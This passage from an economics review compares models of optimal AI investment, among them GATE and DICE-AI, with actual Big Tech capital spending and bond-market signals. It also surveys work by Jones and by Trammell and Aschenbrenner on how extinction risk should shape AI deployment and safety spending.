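Algorithmic efficiency alone has recently been improving about that fast. Once the automation curve starts to rise, AI progress at an ordinary pace is enough for very fast economic growth, provided there are enough chips to run the digital workers. A lower elasticity of substitution between tasks slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, going from 30% to 40% automation adds 15% to output, and growth of 20% a year requires automation to rise by about 12 percentage points a year.

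The shape of the curve is one of the model's most important assumptions, but little evidence supports it. Benzell and Fradkin found that the results are sensitive to the range of compute over which automation happens. They also complain that users can't choose settings that avoid a takeoff. Even with the largest training requirement the website allowed, growth reached 10% by 2030.

### The value of automating a year earlier

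Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the investment by what workers earn, which is about $50 trillion a year worldwide. If full automation would add that much to output every year, bringing it forward by one year adds one more year of $50 trillion. For automation that would otherwise come in T years, the present value of the extra year at an interest rate i is

(50/i) · (e^(−i(T−1)) − e^(−iT)) trillion dollars

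| Full automation would otherwise come in | i = 5% | i = 10% | i = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | $31 trillion | $19 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| 20 years | $19 trillion | $7 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 30 years | $11 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

With a 5% discount rate and automation 20 years away, spending $25 trillion once would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by about 16 months. At a 10% discount rate, it would have to bring automation forward by a little over three years. Spending $25 trillion every year would require a correspondingly larger speedup.

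GATE's preference parameters imply the higher rates. If consumption per person grows by 3% a year, Ramsey's rule gives an interest rate of 5% + 1.45 × 3%, or about 9%. At 20% growth, it gives 34%. Even at 34%, bringing automation forward from five years away to four would be worth about $11 trillion. The planner's large investment makes automation arrive sooner, and the nearer payoff in turn justifies more investment.

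The $50 trillion means different things to a company and to society. A company that replaces workers can collect what their employers used to pay them, but this only moves income from workers to the company's owners. Society gains if the machines add to the work people do, or if people value the time they no longer spend working. In GATE, doubling the work done while ordinary capital stays the same raises output by 57%, or about $60 trillion. So $50 trillion is a reasonable estimate of society's gain if machines do as much work as people do now and people keep working, but it is too low if digital workers eventually outnumber people many times over.

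Because investment brings automation forward, the planner shifts money from ordinary capital to chips years before the chips produce much, and doesn't save less in response to good news. A society with the same θ would save less if the automation date were fixed.

### Adding obstacles

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results more realistic with three optional additions.

In the first, companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner acts as if each dollar of research spending were worth ten cents. This barely changes investment in 2025. One reason may be that research in GATE depends weakly on spending, with a default elasticity of 0.14, so cutting spending to a tenth slows research by only 28%. Most of the cost of fast automation is also likely to be chips, which this change doesn't affect.

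The second addition makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. Together, the two additions reduce initial investment from 24% of output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion.

The third prevents people who lose their tasks from moving to other tasks. With all three in place, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30% around full automation.

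Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain why the model's investment is so much higher than the real figure. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see something important GATE leaves out. They still take the result as some evidence that, leaving aside any harm AI might do, the world was investing too little in it.

### Objections from economists

Of GATE's omissions, the lack of robots is the most likely to affect the investment figure. GATE assumes that computing power is enough to do any job, including mining and cleaning. Benzell and Fradkin argue that full automation would require replacing most of the world's physical capital, which could take a long time even with very capable AI. Epoch AI concedes the point, and had already named the lack of robots as a cause of unrealistic results such as the 20% of output in its launch post. If physical work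 needs expensive equipment as well as chips, each chip is worth less until that equipment exists, so there is less reason to invest quickly.

Benzell and Fradkin also object to using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, however unrelated. They recommend a low value because a few weak links could hold back growth. The economist Ben Golub makes a related criticism in a review that Epoch AI published. He expects the relationship between people and AI to change over time. An AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, and a constant elasticity can't represent such a shift. He considers this shift one of the changes most likely to alter the model's predictions.

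Other objections concern the planner. Benzell would prefer to let users set the saving rate. Real saving also depends on government deficits and on who owns the machines. His proposal would make it easier to see how much growth comes from saving, but it would also remove GATE's calculation of how much people should save, which is the more unusual part of the model.

Competition could raise or lower actual investment, since rivals share the benefits of a company's research but may also overspend in a race. They may also train nearly the same model several times, so Benzell suggests dividing training compute by five, the number of leading laboratories. If a tenfold increase in compute automates 15% of tasks, this adjustment lowers automation by about ten percentage points, which would delay growth more than prevent it. Golub adds that companies don't bear all the harm that AI could cause, so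 slower research might be better for society. He still recommended the paper for publication and called the model an impressive achievement.

Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, and digital workers do no research. They can speed up research only by raising output, some of which the planner then spends on it. Epoch AI starts from an estimate of 1.25 for the returns to software research, but assumes that 1% more spending adds only 0.35% to researchers' effort. The returns to spending are therefore about 0.44, well below the threshold for acceleration through software alone. If AI could do the research, more money would buy proportionally more researchers, and the figure might return to 1.25.

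Potlogea and Ho reply to both sides that the model's omissions push its results in both directions. They argue against both confidence that explosive growth is impossible and near-certainty that it will happen. They warn that adding more and more obstacles could amount to choosing the model's answer in advance. The same concern applies to the starting assumption that enough compute will eventually automate everything. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts rather than its own expectations, and warns in its documentation that the program can fail to find the best plan for some settings.

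### Investment that first falls and then rises

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) models AI very differently, by adding an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economics model. A planner again chooses between consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment, but AI both speeds up technological progress and raises capital's share of income as machines take over tasks.

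Ye and colleagues consider two possibilities. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. In both cases, the optimal share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises.

To explain the path of optimal investment, *Investing in Intelligence* runs the model with one channel at a time. When AI only speeds up technological progress, investment starts high and declines, because ideas get harder to find and each unit of AI adds less to growth. When AI only automates tasks, investment generally rises. This is partly because output per worker is A·(K/L)^γ, where γ is capital's share, so raising γ through automation adds more output when each worker has more capital. Every time capital per worker doubles,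 the gain from another percentage point of γ increases by about 0.7% of output. With both channels, the effect of technological progress dominates early and the effect of automation dominates later.

If AI resembles information technology, optimal investment in AI without climate damage is about 2.1% of output in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100. Warming reduces output and therefore the return on AI. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, optimal investment in 2100 is 5.1% of output if climate policy stays weak and 12.7% if warming stays below 2°C.

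| | GATE | DICE-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI does | Adds digital workers | Speeds up technological progress and raises capital's share |
| Limit to automation | None, with enough compute | Capital's share approaches a preset limit |
| Other technology | Constant | Improves, and faster with AI |
| Source of AI's effect on growth | Estimates of compute needs and research returns | Published forecasts, or past industrial revolutions |
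| Cost of expanding quickly | Rises steeply for chips | No extra cost, but AI capital can't move to other uses |

Ye and colleagues set the size of AI's effect in DICE-AI to match published forecasts or historical growth, and the planner then decides how much to invest. DICE-AI's lower growth follows from these settings, so it is not independent evidence against GATE.

The two models are closer on early investment than these percentages suggest. For AI like an industrial revolution, under the best climate policy, Ye and colleagues report about $40 billion of spending on reducing emissions in 2025, or 0.2 cents for each dollar invested in AI. This implies AI investment of about $20 trillion, with a range of $14 trillion to $30 trillion because the reported figures are rounded. Even AI that raises growth to only 4.1% by the end of the century could therefore justify immediate investment on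 GATE's scale. For AI like earlier information technology, the same calculation gives about $4 trillion in 2030.

In DICE-AI, the choice of discounting values affects the value of AI about as much as the kind of AI does. With discounting based on a survey of economists, AI of the information-technology kind is worth a permanent 7% increase in consumption, before climate effects. It is worth 47% with the values from Stern's review and less than 4% with Nordhaus's earlier values.

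## Actual investment in AI compared with the optimum

GATE's planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025. That year, the five American companies that pay for most AI data centres spent $381 billion on capital equipment. The planner counts the benefits to everyone, whereas real investors count only their own returns, compete with each other, and depend on people who have income to save. They may also expect less from AI than the model assumes. In that case, the gap would come from different beliefs about the technology and wouldn't show that markets are failing.

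### Gains to others and losses to rivals

Suppose a company can develop an AI model that will earn it $40 billion, $15 billion of which would otherwise have gone to a rival. Customers gain $20 billion more than they pay, and other companies gain $10 billion by copying the methods. Society gains 40 + 20 + 10 − 15, or $55 billion, but the company will go ahead only if development costs less than $40 billion. If customers gain just $5 billion and nobody can copy the methods, society gains $30 billion, but the company will still spend up to $40 billion, which is $10 billion more than society gains.

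Economists call the gains to customers and imitators *spillovers*, and the profit taken from rivals *business stealing*. A company invests too little if spillovers are larger and too much if business stealing is larger. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both among American companies in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They found that spillovers were larger, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

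These findings apply to research more than to chips, because a rival can copy an algorithm but has to pay to use someone else's data centre. Since most AI investment goes into equipment, spillovers can explain only part of the gap, and in GATE they barely change the optimum for 2025.

Competition may instead push spending above the optimum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may invest heavily without believing that transformative AI is close, because it would be catastrophic for them if a rival got there first. The economist Caleb Maresca's post *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, predicting "overbuild" because everybody would race.

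Households could also race each other to accumulate wealth. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour, so households save more beforehand and accept a lower productive return on their capital. If all households do this, none gains much advantage over the others.

### When automation reduces saving

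Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described the opposite danger in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, people are unskilled when young and skilled when old. Smart machines replace young workers but make older ones more productive. Because the young earn less, they invest less in their own skills and in capital. The next generation then starts with less of both, so its wages are lower still. The decline eventually levels off, but each generation can be worse off than the last.

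A simpler version shows why a high return may not prevent this. Young people work and save half of their wages. Old people own all the capital and consume everything they have. The number of workers is fixed, and output is A·K^α, where K is the capital stock and α is capital's share of income. At first α is a third and A is 3, which keeps K constant at 1. New machines then raise A by 10% and α to a half.

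| | Capital | Output | Wages | Return per generation, before depreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the machines | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| When they arrive | 1.00 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 165% |
| One generation later | 0.83 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 182% |
| Two generations later | 0.75 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 191% |
| In the long run | 0.68 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 200% |

Output rises by 10% and then falls to 9% below where it started. The return on capital doubles while the capital stock shrinks by a third. The old receive the high return and soon spend it, and the young earn too little to replace what the old consume.

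Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs extended the idea in *Robots Are Us* (2015). In the model, programmers write code, which is used with capital to make goods, and other workers provide services. When code starts to last longer, it is worth more, so programmers earn more at first. But old code accumulates until it competes with new code. Programmers' pay then falls, and some move into services, which lowers wages there too. Saving then falls, leaving the economy with plenty of code and little capital.

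The decline depends on how much the machines raise output. In the example, wages would not fall if output rose by a third when the machines arrived, and long-run output falls only if the initial gain is less than about 15%. The decline also requires that old people leave nothing to their children, that foreigners don't lend, and that the young don't save a larger share of their wages when the return rises. In this two-period setting, the share they save is constant if θ is one and rises with the return if θ is below one.

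The most doubtful assumption is that old people, who own the capital, don't save. This contradicts the evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite. But if the assumption holds, full automation is the worst case. When machines do every job, output is B·K and there are no wages, so the young have nothing to invest and the capital is gone within a generation. Ramsey's planner with θ = 2 would instead invest about half of output at a high B.

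Redistribution between generations reverses the result. If the government in the example takes 21% of capital income and gives it to the young, the young again have 2.00 and save enough to keep the capital stock at 1. Output stays at 3.30, and the old keep 1.30, compared with 1.00 before the machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff likewise found that such transfers can make every generation better off. Less targeted policies can make things worse. In *Robots Are Us*, requiring all code to be open source can do so because programmers earn less from writing it and so have less to save.

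### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Knowing what investors expect would help separate weak expectations from market failure. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes looking at long-term real interest rates. By Ramsey's rule, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

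Expected extinction also raises the interest rate, as an increase in ρ would, because nobody needs savings after it. Chow and colleagues support this with evidence on individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. The winning company may also not be publicly listed.

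Because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in a January 2023 online post that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or markets were badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real rates, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth over ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, or about half a point on average, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1–10% of the variation in rates. They also excluded cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so their data are weak evidence about a jump to 30% growth. Still, with θ at a half, Ramsey's rule would put the real rate at 16% if growth reached 30%.

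A more basic problem is that a modest chance of explosive growth barely raises bond yields. Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, but growth might jump to 30% in ten years and raise the rate to 31%. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 55 cents today if growth stays normal and less than a fifth of a cent if it jumps. Weighting the two prices by their probabilities gives the following yields.

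| Chance of explosive growth in ten years | 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.35% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 21% |

Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the future in which growth stays normal, so the yield stays low until explosive growth is close to certain. An equal chance of extinction in ten years would have almost the same effect.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the 30-year yield on American inflation-linked bonds was 2.7% in May 2026. In this example, that yield matches a 20% chance of explosive growth. But if the yield would have been 2.7% without AI, it matches a zero chance, and nobody knows the underlying rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The yield is good evidence that investors, unlike GATE's planner, don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but it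 can't show whether they put the chance at 2% or 20%.

### Why good news about AI might lower interest rates

Chow and colleagues list several exceptions to their argument. Interest rates also depend on how uncertain growth is, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. Growing richer gives people no reason to save less if new goods keep extra consumption as valuable as before, or if people care only about how much they consume compared with others. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the related objection that "economic growth" isn't really one thing.

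Inequality might even reverse the effect on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a later model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Maresca's earlier model, which included a race for wealth, interest rates rose before AI arrived.

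Bond yields around the release of new AI models offer a more direct test. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields on US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Inflation-linked yields fell too.

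Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the date in a public forecast of general AI's arrival moved closer afterward. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it did. Around the other 13, the changes were small and could have been due to chance. The pattern persisted when they controlled for other economic news, and leaving out any one release changed little. But 30 releases are a small sample, and one of their stricter tests found no significant effect over the six weeks.

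If Ramsey's rule holds with θ = 2, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by 1.5 percentage points. It is hard to believe that better AI models made investors so much more pessimistic about growth, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations.

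One explanation, as in Maresca's later model, is that shareholders gain from AI while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. A third is that faster growth could make government debt safer, but this has less support because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

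The idea that the wealthy save their gains is almost the reverse of *Robots Are Us*, where automation moves income to people who don't save, and capital becomes scarce and expensive. So far, falling yields and the boom in AI spending fit the first mechanism better, but the large wage losses that could start the second have not yet happened.

### What companies spend

Wachter and Wachter collected figures on capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company reports. The 2026 figures are mostly the companies' own forecasts. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and capacity plans.

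| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending by the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Relative to American GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to American private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending plans for 2026. Amazon now plans to spend $220 billion, $20 billion more than the figure used here (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion, up from $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). These changes bring the total for 2026 to about $795 billion.

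AI spending in 2026 will be a much larger share of American GDP than spending on telecommunications networks was at its late-1990s peak of about 1.5%. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports a Deutsche Bank projection that data-centre spending could reach $4 trillion by 2030. Based on the figures in the table, the five companies alone would spend $2.2 trillion in 2025–27.

GATE's optimum for 2025 was still 66 times what the five companies spent that year, and about 23 times the estimate for 2027. The comparison is inexact because the companies' totals include warehouses and offices but leave out most research costs and spending by all other investors. CoreWeave, xAI and three similar companies add about $38 billion for 2025, which hardly changes the comparison.

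### The beliefs that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become to justify this spending. They assume that investors require a return of 15% a year and that companies keep adding capital until the last unit earns only that. AI equipment also loses 25% of its value each year, so the last unit must earn 40% before depreciation. In their model, if AI becomes twice as productive, companies need twice as much capital to bring the return back down to 40%. The capital stock that companies want therefore grows at the same rate as the productivity they expect.

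Before the boom, $155 billion a year was enough to replace worn-out equipment, which implies a stock of $620 billion. The five companies' spending for 2024–27 adds up to $2,452 billion. Let m be the factor by which the desired stock grew. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies reach the new stock in the first year and then replace 25% of it in each of the next three. In units of the original stock, the four years of spending are then

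0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m = 2,452/620

which gives m = 2.7. Companies are spending as if AI had made this part of the economy 2.7 times as productive. The required return doesn't affect m as long as it stays the same.

Most of the spending comes late in the period, so less of that equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than the formula assumes. If we add up the yearly figures and subtract 25% depreciation each year, the implied boom is a 3.5-fold increase in the stock, to about $2,160 billion. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the timing makes their estimate too low.

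AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so even a 2.7-fold gain raises GDP by 5% by 2030. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Chance | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

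Only the first row follows from the spending. The 50% chances are an assumption chosen to represent maximum uncertainty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* therefore treats the 5% gain as the most useful result for decisions.

In the model, the yearly chance of a boom after 2030 is 4%, a figure derived from share prices. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the dividend yield of large American companies, about 1%, implies real dividend growth of 7% a year. But companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends, so the 4% is probably too high.

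The result also depends on companies having good reasons to spend. If they are competing for the same customers, total spending exaggerates what they jointly expect. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Every company's expectations are still high, but all the companies could be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were in the 1990s. If companies are instead limiting investment to keep prices high, the calculation understates what they expect.

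A 5% gain by 2030 is far more than the 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated by examining which tasks AI can do, but far less than GATE's growth of 23% in a single year. This difference in beliefs could explain much of the investment gap. A company that expects AI to raise GDP by 5% has no reason to invest as if AI would soon do all work, even if the company could keep the whole benefit.

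The same model shows how low interest rates can accompany fast growth. In the version where AI dominates the economy, booms add almost four percentage points a year to expected growth. At the level of risk aversion in Wachter and Wachter's main result, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. The safe rate rises so little because safe bonds are most valuable if no boom comes, as in the example of explosive growth.

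### Can AI investment outgrow the economy that pays for it?

AI spending can grow faster than the economy for a few years by taking a larger share of what the economy produces. By the estimates above, it will grow by 44% in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate while the rest of the American economy grew by 3% a year, it would exceed all of today's kinds of private fixed investment combined by 2032, and GDP by 2038. AI spending has to slow down long before then unless the economy grows faster.

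So far, AI spending has partly replaced other investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that information technology contributed most to American investment growth for three quarters in a row, while spending on housing and other buildings fell. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI accounted for about a fifth of American GDP growth in the year to late 2025, and that business investment in equipment would have shrunk without it.

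Companies can also pay for AI with profits from advertising and retail, or borrow. Oracle set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 for the following year's expansion. But these sources grow slowly compared with AI spending, so eventually AI's own earnings have to fund its expansion. If AI capital earns 40% of its value a year before depreciation and companies reinvest all the earnings, the capital stock can grow by 15% a year. To grow by 44% a year, it would have to earn 69%.

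Even at the lower rate of 40%, a stock of $2,160 billion requires about $865 billion of income a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though data centres also serve many other customers.

AI investment could fall even if companies are right about the technology, because they spend more each year while building up their capital than they need to maintain it. In Wachter and Wachter's model, if there is no further boom, companies need to spend only $441 billion a year after 2030 to replace worn-out equipment, less than half of the estimated spending for 2027. Spending would stay at the 2027 level only if companies kept wanting more capital.

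## How the risk of catastrophe changes the decision

GATE's planner weighs the benefits of AI against the consumption people give up to pay for it, but ignores the risk that AI kills everyone. How that risk affects the best level of investment depends on whether the investment causes the risk.

Suppose humanity faces a 1% yearly chance of extinction from existing nuclear weapons, however much it invests in AI. Like the risk of shutdown for a single agent, this adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate, ρ. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also includes unavoidable extinction risk in ρ. In the linear economy with θ = 2, raising ρ from 2% to 3% lowers the best saving rate from 33% to 25% if capital returns 6%, but only from 47% to 45% if it returns 30%.

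If an investment itself raises the risk of catastrophe, the cost of that added risk must be subtracted from its return, and can eliminate it. Suppose $1,000 of extra AI equipment per person earns $300 a year after depreciation, but raises the yearly chance that everyone dies by 1 in 100,000. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so the added risk costs each person $100 a year and reduces the return from 30% to 20%. An increase of 3 in 100,000 would reduce the return to zero. The company that owns the equipment would still earn 30%, because it bears almost none of this cost.

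### How long to run a dangerous technology

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, using the AI for one more year means an expected loss of 0.06 years' consumption (1% of six) for each future year of life. The gain is 0.10, so people should go ahead. At 2%, the loss is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so they should never start.

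As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, because extra consumption matters less to them. They should stop when this value, v, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe, which is 10 in the 1% case. If c is consumption relative to today, v is 6 + ln c when θ = 1 and 7c − 1 when θ = 2, so v reaches 10 at a much lower level of consumption when θ = 2.

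| θ | Years of use at 1% danger | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says he made up the figures of 1% and 2%. With θ = 1, the optimal time to use AI falls from 40 years at an annual risk of 1% to about seven years at 1.5% and to zero at about 1.7%. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

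### A single gamble

The role of θ is easier to see in a one-time gamble. If people accept, either consumption rises tenfold forever or everyone dies. If they refuse, consumption stays the same.

Suppose well-being is zero for a dead person and 6 for life today, a figure chosen to match the value of a year of life. With θ = 1, well-being is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's level, so a tenfold rise in consumption takes it to 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving times 8.3 is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With θ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so the same rise takes it only to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is about 13%.

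| Consumption rises by a factor of | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinity | Anything short of 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

With θ = 2, people already have 6 of the 7 points of utility they could ever get from consumption, so they should never accept a risk of extinction above 1/7, or about 14%. With θ = 1 there is no such limit, and a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of θ above 1.

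Poorer people have more to gain. With θ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26% for the tenfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 6.5%. Since everyone faces the same extinction risk, no single level suits them all.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a fuller model, Jones lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and assumes that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI brings either 10% growth or infinite consumption immediately, at the price of a one-time risk of extinction. It may also halve the death rate. These are the highest risks worth taking:

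| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With θ = 2, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite consumption is 7.1%. This is half the limit in the single gamble, because people who refuse AI now will still get richer.

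Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because their value doesn't depend on extra consumption, which is worth less the richer people are. Lower mortality adds years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. In this model, people discount the future at 2% a year, and one percentage point of that comes from the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more. That alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%, even if AI doesn't make anyone richer.

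But the choice in Jones's model is between AI now and AI never. Suppose the risk is 10% today, θ is 2, and AI would bring both 10% growth and longer lives. Taking the risk is then far better than giving up AI forever. Waiting a year is better still if safety work during that year cuts the risk by more than about half a percentage point, because a year's delay loses so little in this model. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and treats his cutoffs as a guide for when it no longer can. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of his paper, adds the option of a pause. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code had missed the best solution, and a pause is optimal in some cases.

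### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

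How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In the main case, the risk is 1% over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that amount, or a quarter of the total risk. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and, with θ = 2, comes out of consumption that people value more.

The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States in 2026, that is about $5 trillion a year, more than six times what the five largest AI investors plan to spend on capital equipment. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3%. If spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%.

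Nobody has measured how effective spending to reduce the risk would be, so Jones also runs ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The optimal share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations but zero in a third, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. With an initial risk of 0.1% and everything else as in the main case, even the first dollar would be better spent on consumption.

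I would trust the sign of this result more than its size.

It assumes that society could usefully spend trillions of dollars a year on safety, though people would first have to be trained to do the work. Companies also have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to others, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### When faster growth is safer

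The models discussed so far treat refusing AI as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption because dangerous technologies already exist. A society that stops developing technology but keeps a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and is certain to die out eventually. To survive indefinitely, it has to keep reducing the yearly risk towards zero.

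If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, faster growth lowers the total risk. Suppose the next stage of development takes 20 years at a risk of 0.5% a year, for a total of about 10%. At twice the pace, society gets through the same stage in ten years, which roughly halves the total. The yearly risk may rise sooner, so faster growth can look more dangerous to people living through it while making survival more likely.

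Wealth can also pay for safety. In the model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up to lower the risk. At first people are poor, so the planner accepts new dangers as they arrive, and the risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this pattern a *Kuznets curve*. Society has any chance of surviving forever only if θ is above one and it is possible to lower the risk by holding consumption constant and putting all new productive capacity into safety.

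In an illustrative simulation with θ = 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided the jump but carried a one-time extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, survival would become less likely. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI higher than that, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

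Trammell and Aschenbrenner use *transition risk* to mean the danger that comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others happen at the same time, faster development doesn't change the total risk. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, because people have less time to learn from each experiment, the total risk doubles even though development takes half as long.

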